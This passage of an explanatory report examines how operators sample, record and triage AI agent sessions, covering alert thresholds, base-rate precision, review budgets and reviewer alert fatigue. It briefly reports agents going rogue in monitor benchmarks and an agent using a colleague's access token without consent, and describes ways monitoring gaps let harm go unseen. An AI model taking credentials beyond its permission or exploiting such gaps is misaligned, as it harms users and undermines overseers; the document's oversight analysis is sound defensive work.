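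| Group | Sessions | Sampled | Satisfied in sample | Each counts as | Estimated satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential or payment | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 20 | 72,000 |
| All others | 900,000 | 5,000 | 4,600 | 180 | 828,000 |

The unweighted average of the sample is 8,200 out of 10,000, or 82%. The weighted estimate is 900,000 out of 1,000,000, the correct 90%. The margin of error grows from 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, while the chance that a day's sample contains a harmful session rises from 9.6% to 34%. Quality monitoring loses very little precision here, so its conflict with safety monitoring depends partly on how sessions are sampled.

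The correction works only if the operator records each session's chance of selection. Dapper's adaptive scheme stored this probability with every trace, and *Harness-Bench* also recorded it for every run. Without it, tail sampling can badly mislead a quality team. If 5% of a million sessions end in an error and the operator keeps all of those plus 5% of the rest, errors make up 51% of the stored sessions.

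Weighting also has limits. In the example, the daily estimate of harmful sessions would usually be zero and sometimes far above the true 10, because one harmful session counts as 20 if it comes from the risky group and as 180 if it comes from the other. Reweighting cannot recover what happened in a group that the operator gave no chance of selection. And if the staff read only 100 sessions a day, split equally between the two groups, they will still wait about 243 days for a harmful one, down from 1,000.

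*EviSearch* (2026) compares targeted with random review outside safety monitoring, using a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials. The system sends a table entry to a human reviewer when its two AI agents disagree. The entries it selected made up 15.6% of the table but contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of entries at random raised it to only 93.0%. The other 60% of the errors were in entries the system had not selected, so there is reason to keep some random review alongside targeted review. Errors in the table were also far more common than serious harm is likely to be, so the size of the gain may not carry over to safety monitoring.

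### Finding failures and estimating rates in MATRI

A sample that is good for finding failures may be useless for estimating how common they are. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot in India that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care and directs users with danger signs to urgent care. After its launch in January 2026, reviewers examined a filtered set of conversations every week, with duplicates removed, for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalation and technical faults. They changed their procedure as they discovered new kinds of failure. These methods help reviewers find failures but distort estimates of how often they occur. For instance, a fault that occurred 50 times may count only once after duplicates are removed. Jha and colleagues used the weekly review to find recurring failures and improve the system, and did not calculate a safety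 rate from it.

The statistical analyses compared users whom the platform had randomly assigned to MATRI or to an older question-answering system. Over 14 days, the 14,961 MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person as the 15,038 users of the older system. An automated classifier, which was not told which system had received each message, also counted the messages that concerned maternal health, described a symptom or gave personal details. These analyses did not measure how often the chatbot missed an emergency.

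Among 781 questions from the platform's earlier users, MATRI's safety rules flagged 17, only four of them as emergencies. Experts agreed with 15 of the 17 decisions, including all four emergencies, but checking the flagged questions could not show which emergencies the rules had missed. The team therefore also tested MATRI on questions based on 150 invented patient profiles, in three languages. It escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care, including 131 of the 135 immediate emergencies. Invented cases can measure how well a system catches rare events without months of waiting, but only for the situations their writers thought of.

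### What the records leave out

The record of a sampled session can lack the content a reviewer needs. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, OpenTelemetry's standard for recording calls to AI models, leaves out instructions, user messages and model replies by default because they are large and often sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A default record of the GitHub case might therefore leave out the token.

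OpenTelemetry recommends that live services that handle sensitive data or large volumes store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put a reference to it in the trace. The software that uploads the content should run whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. An operator could then store the full text of every session and let only a few investigators read it, while reliability engineers work from a sample of traces without content. If the sampler drops a trace, the reference is lost too, so the operator needs another way to find the text.

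Some customers may forbid the operator to store their sessions. According to the tail sampler's documentation, a program can mark a trace so that the sampler discards it even when another rule, such as the one for errors, would keep it. An operator could use that mark to comply, but would then have to detect any harm during the session or learn of it from someone else.

Deletion limits how far back an investigator can look. Dapper's users wanted traces to remain available for at least two weeks. An operator that keeps every session for two weeks can examine any incident reported in that time. If it keeps 1%, the relevant session will be missing 99 times out of 100, however long the operator stores the sample. The same disk space can hold every session for one day or 1% of sessions for 100 days, and in the invented service either store would contain about ten harmful sessions. The complete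 day lets staff reconstruct yesterday's incident, including any linked sessions from that day, while the longer sample shows whether poor answers have become more common over the past three months. OpenTelemetry suggests moving unsampled data to cheap storage in case it is needed, which could let the operator keep a complete record for longer.

Finally, agents can act through tools that the logging system does not cover. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to manually add recording for tool calls that its automatic methods miss, but developers can do this only for calls they know about. Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospital staff may set up their own uses of a language model and never report them for monitoring. Monitoring can also be switched off, and a later section describes monitors that were not running in July 2026. Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate how many of Google's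 programs supported tracing, because Dapper could not detect a program that produced no traces. Outside records can expose such gaps. If a payment provider lists 5,000 payments by an agent and the operator's logs contain 4,900, nobody at the company could have reviewed the other 100.

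## How alert thresholds and alert budgets are set

Staff can read only a few sessions, even when every session is fully recorded, so on a large service they usually use a detector to select which ones to read. The detector gives each session a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a session raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but adds many more harmless ones to the queue. The best threshold depends on how rare the harm is, how much staff can read and how much damage a missed session would do.

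### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

A detector's recall is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. A reviewer who opens an alert wants to know something else: how likely it is to be real. That is the detector's precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, and it depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

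Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a million people will include 100 who are sick. Of those, 99 will test positive, along with 9,999 healthy people, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

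Axelsson then considers a small computer network with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. If the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% would be real. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. When events are rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall.

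Axelsson had to assume these numbers. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured some of them at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where network monitoring produced 115 million alerts in about four years. The nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Agents are likely to cause many alerts of this kind. An agent that uses a colleague's access token with the colleague's consent may leave the same log entries as the agent in the GitHub case, which had no consent. Even with this many alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period were undetectable from the network alerts.

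Tests of agent monitors can make precision look much better than it would be in use. In *StepShield* (2026), agents went rogue in 8.1% of the test runs, a base rate the paper calls realistic. An AI model acting as a judge flagged 95.4% of those runs and 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were real. In the invented service, where 10 of 1,000,000 daily sessions are harmful, the same judge would raise about 56,000 alerts a day, and roughly 1 in 5,900 would be real. For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that a monitor's F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is of little use for predicting its performance in deployment.

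Much lower alert rates are possible. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations, or less than 1 in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, although employees can report only what they notice.

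### Setting a threshold for staff who can read 100 alerts

Suppose the hypothetical operator can run its detector at either of two settings. Its staff can still read only 100 sessions a day, which they choose at random from the alerts.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Precision | Harms found by reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
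| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 105 | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8 |

The strict setting misses half of the harmful sessions, yet the staff find five times as many with it as with the loose setting. Cutting alerts to make the reviewers' work bearable may therefore also improve safety. However, a team that could read more than about 560 alerts a day would find more harmful sessions at the loose setting, and a team that could read all 1,009 would find nine instead of five.

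The strict setting can also hide one kind of harm completely, and the daily totals don't reflect this. Suppose a harm happens once a day and always scores between the two thresholds. At the loose setting, the staff have about a 10% chance of reading each case, so they will probably discover the problem within a few weeks. At the strict setting, none of these cases will enter the queue, so reviewing it will never reveal the problem.

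If the detector ranks sessions by score, the staff can keep the loose threshold and read the 100 highest-scoring alerts. They will do about as well as they would at the strict setting, and can use a few of their readings to check lower-scoring alerts. This works only if the detector can rank its top cases, and some detectors can't. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a share of harmless sessions receives the maximum score, no threshold can bring the false positive rate below that share. Suppose an AI model rates sessions from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless session in 200. Even the highest threshold would then produce about 5,000 false alerts a day on the invented service.

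The same paper observes that operators usually choose the false positive rate to fit their review capacity, not to reach a target precision. Researchers sometimes assume generous capacity. In one experiment the paper describes, by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), people could review 2% of an agent's runs. On the invented service, that would be 20,000 sessions a day, 200 times what the staff can read.

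An operator also has to decide whether a false alarm budget applies to all tasks together or to each group of tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors that read a model's internal activity, notes that a limit on the overall false alarm rate does not limit the rate for each group. If coding agents cause most of the false alarms, a threshold high enough to keep the total within budget may be higher than necessary for agents that make payments. Separate thresholds would solve this, but to set them the operator needs enough harmful and harmless examples from each group.

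### Google's limits on pages

Reviewers can leave an alert in a queue until the morning, but a page interrupts someone immediately, so reliability teams strictly limit pages. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing a report. Google wants a typical shift to have none, because a service that pages someone every day will exceed the limit as soon as anything else breaks.

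Two incidents per shift is four a day. Even the strict detector's 105 alerts would far exceed that, without counting ordinary outages. Google counts several alerts with the same cause as one incident and recommends grouping them, which helps when a broken database sets off 50 alarms but would not help much with 100 unrelated false positives. Most safety alerts would therefore have to wait in a queue, and a harmful agent could continue for hours before anyone looked at the alert.

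Google's rules for individual pages suit safety alerts better than the limit does. Google wants every page to be urgent and actionable, and to concern a problem that users notice or soon will. The problem should also be new and require thought, because software should handle routine ones. An alert about a borrowed credential could be urgent, new and difficult, and the engineer could act on it by revoking the credential. It would fail only the requirement that users notice the problem or soon will.

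Google's *On-Call* recommends running a new paging alert in test mode for about a week, for example by having it email its author. The team uses the number of alerts to predict how much of the pager budget it will use, and then the whole team approves or rejects it. A week is long enough to find out whether an alert is noisy. But if the alert looks for an event that happens once a year on average, there is a 98% chance that the event won't happen during the test and the team won't learn whether the alert detects it.

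A team could later remove such an alert under another rule. Google recommends that alert configuration that a team rarely uses should be "up for removal", and mentions less than once a quarter as the standard in some teams. If an event happens at random times, once a year on average, the chance that a given quarter contains none is e^(−1/4), or 78%. An alert that never gives a false alarm would be silent in those quarters and would repeatedly become a candidate for removal. A less accurate alert, with one false alarm a month, would pass this test, but only about 8% of its alerts would be real. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the basis for Google's chapter, Ewaschuk calls alerts that are right less than half the time "broken" and advises teams to err on the side of removing noisy ones.

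Google and Ewaschuk both leave room for exceptions. Google exempts narrow security auditing and counts exposed private content as a symptom. Somebody can also argue for keeping an alert that is "up for removal". Ewaschuk discusses a service that succeeds 99.99% of the time and has a known fault affecting 0.001% of requests, which is also the rate of harm in the invented service. Ordinary failures hide the fault, so alerting directly on its cause may be simplest. When a new page would take a team over its budget, *On-Call* recommends working on the system's stability rather than automatically rejecting the page. Safety monitoring is mainly at risk when teams adopt the numerical limits and forget the exceptions.

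### The Bigtable team's decision to relax its target

Google's best-known example of cutting alerts concerns Bigtable, a storage system that many of its products use. The team's service target was once based on the average speed experienced by a simulated customer, and the slowest 5% of requests were often so slow that they dominated the average. The system emailed engineers when performance approached the limit and paged them when it crossed the limit, sending huge numbers of both alerts. Engineers spent much of their time looking for the few alerts that required action. They often missed the problems that affected users, and they left some pages unanswered.

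The team responded by turning off the email alerts and temporarily basing its target on the 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of requests finish. Meanwhile, it worked hard to improve Bigtable's performance. Engineers who were no longer paged at all hours had time to fix long-term faults in Bigtable and the storage layers beneath it. Google concludes that temporarily relaxing the alerts helped the team build a better service sooner.

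The team lost little by switching off emails that it had no time to investigate. Relaxing the target was a bigger concession, because the slowest quarter of requests could become much slower without affecting the new measure. The team could accept this because it already understood many of the faults, and a slow request usually does limited damage. A safety team would need similar knowledge before doing the same. Muting alerts that it had investigated and traced to a harmless cause would give it time to fix the detector, but if it muted alerts only because there were too many, it would not know whether it was missing real problems.

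Google's *On-Call* says that relaxing a threshold is rarely the right response to a page for teams whose alerts already follow their service targets and users' symptoms. In its invented example, a team with a budget of two incidents a shift regularly gets five. The team records the cause of every outage, finds that human error is the second most common source of new faults, and automates risky manual changes rather than loosening its thresholds.

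### Weighing false alerts against missed harm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes two ways to choose a threshold. An operator can set a budget for false alarms and detect as much as possible within it, as in the examples above. Alternatively, it can assign a value to each kind of outcome and choose the threshold with the highest expected value. The second method shows why quality and safety alerts need different thresholds.

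Let *p* be the probability that a session is harmful, given what the detector knows. A false alert costs *C*, and missing a harmful session costs *L*. If the operator raises an alert, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does not, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. An alert is therefore worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which means that:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule that also accounts for the costs of correct decisions. The rule can justify acting on something that is probably untrue. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

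Suppose a false alert costs $100 in staff time. For a quality fault that costs $50, the alert threshold is a probability of 100 ÷ (100 + 50), or 67%. For a harmful action that costs $1,000,000, it is 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000,000), or about 1 in 10,000. An operator that used 67% for both would ignore a session with an even chance of causing $1,000,000 of damage, while one that used 1 in 10,000 for both would spend $100 checking possible quality faults with an expected cost of half a cent. Ewaschuk's 50% standard is right only when a false alert and a miss cost the same.

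The simple formula assumes that a true alert costs nothing to handle. If every investigation costs $100, whether or not the alert is real, an alert is worth investigating only when *p* × *L* exceeds $100. The threshold for the serious harm hardly changes, but a $50 fault no longer justifies an individual investigation, even if it is certain. The operator would do better to study a sample of such faults.

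The same reasoning can be used to estimate the value that a limited alert budget implicitly places on preventing harm. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 900 false alerts a day and four real ones. At $100 each, the false alerts cost $90,000, or $22,500 for each additional harmful session detected. A company that declines to hire staff to review the extra alerts is acting as if preventing one of those harms were worth less than $22,500. That may be reasonable for some harms, but a team that inherited a limit of 100 alerts a day has not made that judgement itself.

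In practice, operators rarely know *p* or *L* well. A detector's score is often not a true probability, especially if its developers trained it on a much higher share of harmful examples than it will meet in use. Elkan shows how to correct for a changed base rate. If a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions scores a session at 99%, the corrected probability of harm for the invented service is about 0.1%. The 1 in 10,000 threshold corresponds to a detector score of about 91%. Checking that 91% is right would be slow, because reviewers would have to read about 10,000 sessions with scores near it to expect to find one that is harmful.

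The harm done by a false alert also depends on how many others there are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with 125 agent actions that its researchers labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and an AI model gives the others a risk score from 0 to 100. In the simulation, dangerous actions get through if they score below the threshold or if a reviewer overlooks them, which becomes more likely as the reviewer's load grows. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. The researchers assumed this link between load and mistakes and did not test human reviewers. Studies of real reviewers are covered in the next section.

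Some security teams instead start by deciding what share of real threats they can tolerate missing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes filters that remove as many alerts as possible while staying within that limit, typically under 2%. One filter in the survey, which its developers tested on a company's real alerts, kept 99.6% of the most critical ones with a false positive rate of 0.001%. A detector of harmful agent sessions with those rates would raise about 20 alerts a day on the invented service, and half would be real. However, the result comes from one organisation and one class of alert, and similar accuracy may not be possible for agents when what counts as misconduct depends on what a user had permitted.

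### Deciding which alerts to read first

When there are more alerts than staff can review, the order of the queue determines which ones they read. Reviewing alerts in order of arrival soon fails. At the loose setting, the invented service adds 1,009 alerts a day and the staff clear 100, so after 30 days the backlog would be about 27,000 and a new alert would wait nine months.

Teams can rank alerts by frequency and business impact. Huo and colleagues advise companies to rank users' reports this way and to test for the most likely kinds of failure first. Google similarly suggests ranking bugs by the number of pages they cause. Here is how different rankings would treat three invented kinds of alert.

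| Kind of alert | Alerts a day | Chance that it is real | Loss if real | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a refund | 600 | 60% | $50 | $30 |
| Agent repeating a failed step | 300 | 90% | $10 | $9 |
| Use of another person's credential | 20 | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Staff who rank alerts by frequency will use all 100 readings on refunds. If they rank by the chance that an alert is real, they will read the alerts about repeated steps instead. Under either method, they never open a credential alert. If they rank by expected loss, they read all 20 credential alerts first and still have time for 80 about refunds. This leaves a fifth fewer readings for quality monitoring, which is acceptable only because the operator has kept the number of credential alerts small.

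Huo and colleagues don't specify how to combine frequency with impact. Multiplying the two would put the credential alerts first in this example if the company counted losses to outsiders as business impact. But companies usually estimate frequency from past reports. A harm that nobody has reported has a recorded frequency of zero, so multiplying would rank it last, whatever damage it could do. Yang and colleagues found evidence for nearly the opposite approach at the supercomputing centre, where rare or abnormal alert patterns could help separate true attacks from the rest.

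Expected loss also leaves out whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, the reviewer's ability to intervene and the cost of the review. By that standard, an alert about an agent that still holds a stolen credential should come before one about money that is already gone. In the paper's benchmark, this ranking did about as well as one based on risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers, and better on another. That advantage depends partly on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could act on.

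Security teams have the longest experience with such queues. *Alert Prioritisation in Security Operations Centres* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) reviews the criteria and methods that these teams use. It compares systems that rank alerts automatically with systems that share the work between software and analysts, who can change an alert's priority when they know more about its context. Ndichu and colleagues cite the review as part of the evidence that ranking by severity alone is inadequate. A common alternative combines severity with the detector's confidence, the importance of the affected machine, the user's privileges and recent behaviour, and known patterns of attack. For agents, an equivalent score would include which tools a session could use and whose data it could reach. Software can calculate this score only if the company keeps an accurate inventory of both.

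Another method adds up risk scores for each user or machine and raises an alert only when the total passes a threshold. This could reveal harm spread over several sessions, like the copied password in the previous section. But a single disastrous action could go unnoticed if its score fell below the threshold. Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evidence on how well commercial versions work.

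Machine learning can take over part of the ranking, but it performs badly on events unlike those in its training data and can give wrong answers about them with high confidence. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two models. The first assigns each alert a priority, and the second determines whether to accept that priority or send the alert to an analyst. The analyst's answers train the second model and go into a store of checked alerts. In tests on two public collections of network attacks, the system ranked critical alerts 13% to 16% more accurately than the comparison methods on one collection and 60% to 67% more accurately on the other. On the first, it also sent 37% fewer alerts to analysts. Ndichu and colleagues rate this as weak evidence because the analysts' feedback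 was simulated and the accuracy measure is unusual. The store of checked alerts could also cause rare harms to be missed. When a new alert matches one in the store, the system reuses the earlier priority without sending the alert to an analyst, so if an analyst once dismissed a harmful action as routine, the next matching alert would get the same low priority.

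## What too many false alarms do to reviewers

The calculations in the previous section assumed that staff recognise every harmful session they open. In practice, people who spend their days on false alerts miss some of the real ones. Security teams call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least three effects with different causes. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring, people overlook things that rarely appear, and they stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong. Rest breaks can restore attention, but they do not remove the causes of the other two effects.

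### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols watched radar screens for the faint marks of German submarines. Despite long training and good reason to concentrate, they missed more marks the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his test, participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second, and reported when it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

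Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three laboratories in which a signal appeared about 30 times an hour. In one, the share of missed signals rose from about 15% to 25%. In the other two, it rose from roughly 30% to almost 50%.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their own performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging participants to pay attention had no effect. It is difficult to tell safety reviewers how well they are performing, because nobody may ever find out that a session they dismissed was harmful.

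These results apply most directly to someone who watches an agent work in real time and has to step in. A reviewer with a queue of alerts can stop, reread and set the pace. In some experiments with complicated displays, people missed signals throughout, but their detection hardly declined over several hours. It may matter more for a shared queue that people detect fewer signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events. A company that hurries its reviewers through more alerts of every kind could therefore miss more real problems, even if the detector's precision stayed the same.

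### Harm that reviewers hardly ever see

Even alert people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in 2005 for visual search, the task of finding an object in a cluttered image. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity usually reduces both correct detections and false alarms. This suggests that observers demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up searching sooner. Some misses may be slips, because observers in one laboratory experiment caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

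Slips are a less convincing explanation when the observers are specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammographers, who look for cancer in breast X-rays, on the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% of them in clinical practice, where few patients have cancer, and 12% in a setting where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Since the cancers were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The settings may have differed in other ways, though, since people who know they are being tested may try harder.

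The result applies only roughly to agent sessions, because a radiologist looks for a shape, while a reviewer has to read a session and judge whether the agent had permission. The rates are comparable, though. Between 0.5% and 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. Reviewers see only the sessions that the detector flags, so the corresponding rate is the detector's precision, which was 0.9% at the loose setting in the previous section. If the staff missed 30% of the harmful sessions they opened, they would find about 0.6 a day instead of 0.9. At the strict setting, 4.8% of alerts were real, so reviewers would probably miss a smaller share, which is another reason to use a precise detector.

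Even when most alerts in the queue are real, reviewers may still miss a rare kind of harm. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. At the strict setting, the invented service produces about 3,150 alerts a month. If only one of them concerns a stolen credential, that is 0.03% of the queue, however many other alerts are real.

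The effect also appears in security work. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. The evidence is limited, because the participants were 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks. Sawyer and Hancock point out that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become worse at spotting the rest. Similarly, improving an agent could make its reviewers more likely to miss the harmful actions that remain.

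### Learned distrust

People also act on an alarm less often when they believe it is less reliable. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators acted on roughly that share of alarms. When operators could check alarms, they checked unreliable ones more often, which slowed them down. When they could not, they tended either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all. Reviewers of agent sessions often cannot check an alarm, because the information about who had permission may be in another system.

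Responding to alarms only as often as they are real is a poor strategy when a miss is very expensive. By the cost rule in the previous section, an alert about a $1,000,000 harm deserves attention even if it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. A reviewer who matched the strict detector's precision would act on one alert in 20. The experiments did not test alarms nearly this unreliable, so real reviewers might behave differently.

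The 2023 experiment tested the effect of false alarms on a security task. The researchers recruited 52 people, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, and asked them to judge 50 alarms. Each alarm concerned a user who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were false. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the alarms were.

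| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the second group's higher share of false alarms, rather than from worse judgement. If a reviewer escalated 83% of real attacks and 21% of false alarms, 80% of their escalations would be real attacks with the first group's mix of alarms, but only 39% would be with the second group's. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly.

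The experiment found no significant drop in the detection of real attacks, but this is only mildly reassuring. The session took less than an hour, and participants in the second group saw only seven real attacks each. Their mean detection rate was 69%, compared with 78% in the first group. Real attacks also made up 14% of their alarms, far more than the 1% at which Sawyer and Hancock found the clearest effect.

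The extra time is easier to interpret. If the invented operator's staff took 40% longer to read each session, they would read 71 a day instead of 100. Some of the extra time in the study may have come from caution. One participant in the second group reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat, whereas people usually associate alert fatigue with carelessly dismissing alarms.

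None of these experiments asked people to review agent sessions. The results are good reason to expect that reviewers of such sessions will miss some harm, but an operator cannot assume that its own staff will miss harm at the same rate.

### Studies of working analysts

The best-known field study, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers, most of them in Britain. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false.

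When the researchers asked what counted as false, they found that analysts used the word for both mistaken alarms and correct but harmless ones. In one example of a mistaken alarm, a customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack. Most of the alarms they called false positives, however, were the harmless kind, described in the previous section as benign triggers. For example, a tool might accurately report outdated software that a company had decided to keep.

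Analysts learn from benign triggers that an alarm can be accurate and still not worth opening. But an agent that deletes customer records with permission one day may delete them without permission the next.

Analysts also described pressure from customers. Some analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks reported many alarms to the customer to be safe. Another analyst said security teams are there "to maintain availability above all else", because customers impose fines when a service goes down. So even security specialists can end up putting a quality target first.

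Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested twelve analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe, who had 30 minutes to judge six alarms from their own systems. They were right in 60 of 72 cases. Two of the six alarms were real threats. In the 24 cases involving those two, the analysts recognised the threat 19 times, wrongly dismissed it four times and gave no answer once. The researchers did not compare heavy and light workloads, so the errors do not measure the effect of fatigue.

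The analysts' explanations were much worse than their decisions. Only 22 of the 72 answers gave both a correct judgement and a correct reason. Eleven analysts recognised that one alarm came from permitted work by software developers, but only one could say why it was harmless. Nine correctly dismissed an alarm about a faulty Wi-Fi connection that resembled an attack, and three of them could explain why. Some participants confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal, which is often good enough for closing a single alert but is a weak basis for a rule that will close thousands.

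### Survey figures and where they come from

Many claims about alert fatigue rest on surveys. The security specialist Anton Chuvakin collects figures from several in *Anton’s Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, 2024) and calls a lot of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". In one survey, teams received an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignored 62% of them. In another, 78% of professionals said an alert takes at least ten minutes to investigate.

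These numbers do not fit together well. Investigating the remaining 38% at ten minutes each would take about 243 hours of work a day, or 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Moosmann and colleagues give the typical size of a SOC team as 2 to 10 people. The surveys covered different organisations, and teams may close many alerts without a proper investigation, so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But both are estimates by busy people, and they do not reliably measure how many real attacks a team misses.

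The source of a figure matters too. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) cites a report by Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attacks, for the claim that 62% of alerts are ignored. Industry figures also appear in academic work. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025), a review of 189 papers, opens its case for AI with a company's estimate that the number of systems to protect grew by 133% in a year.

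A vendor's operating records are better evidence than its surveys, although the vendor still chooses what to publish. The security company Arctic Wolf classed 71% of alerts from more than 10,000 customer environments as false alarms, according to SC Media. Many came from routine events such as a login from an unusual place or a change to a firewall. This matches what analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about benign triggers.

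Chuvakin argues that "alert fatigue" is a poor diagnosis because it can describe several different problems. A team's alerts may be false, true but unimportant, hard to judge, or too numerous. He recalls an analyst who had to open tickets with three other teams and wait two days to find out that one alert was false. Fewer alerts would not have helped much, because the analyst needed faster access to information.

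### From tired reviewers to permanent rules

Reviewers tired by false alarms miss individual alerts. Teams also respond to noisy alerts with changes that hide every similar alert until somebody reverses them. They may mute a rule, raise its threshold, group alerts that look like duplicates or let software close them automatically.

Many of these changes are sensible. One of the alarms that Moosmann and colleagues used came from a scheduled scan for security weaknesses. All twelve analysts recognised it as harmless, and the company's equipment list identified the machine responsible. A rule that closes alerts from that machine during its scheduled scans misses very little. The risk is greater when a team knows an alert is usually harmless but cannot say why, because it then has to base the rule on what the alert looks like rather than its cause.

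Teams are likely to suppress alerts about an agent's failed permission checks. Agents often fail these checks, usually because of ordinary quality faults: a login has expired or nobody has set up the right access. But the GitHub case from the first section also began with an agent that was not logged in.

Suppose the invented service produces 400 alerts a day about failed permission checks, and once every ten days one of these failures leads an agent to take somebody else's credential. A reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right 3,999 times out of 4,000. After a few weeks, the team will probably want to stop reading the alerts.

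If it mutes the rule, the alert for the harmful case disappears along with the rest. If it raises the threshold to 500 failures in a day, it will still learn about a broken login system but never about a single agent. Either change would look like a success in the quality figures, because interruptions would fall and complaints would not rise.

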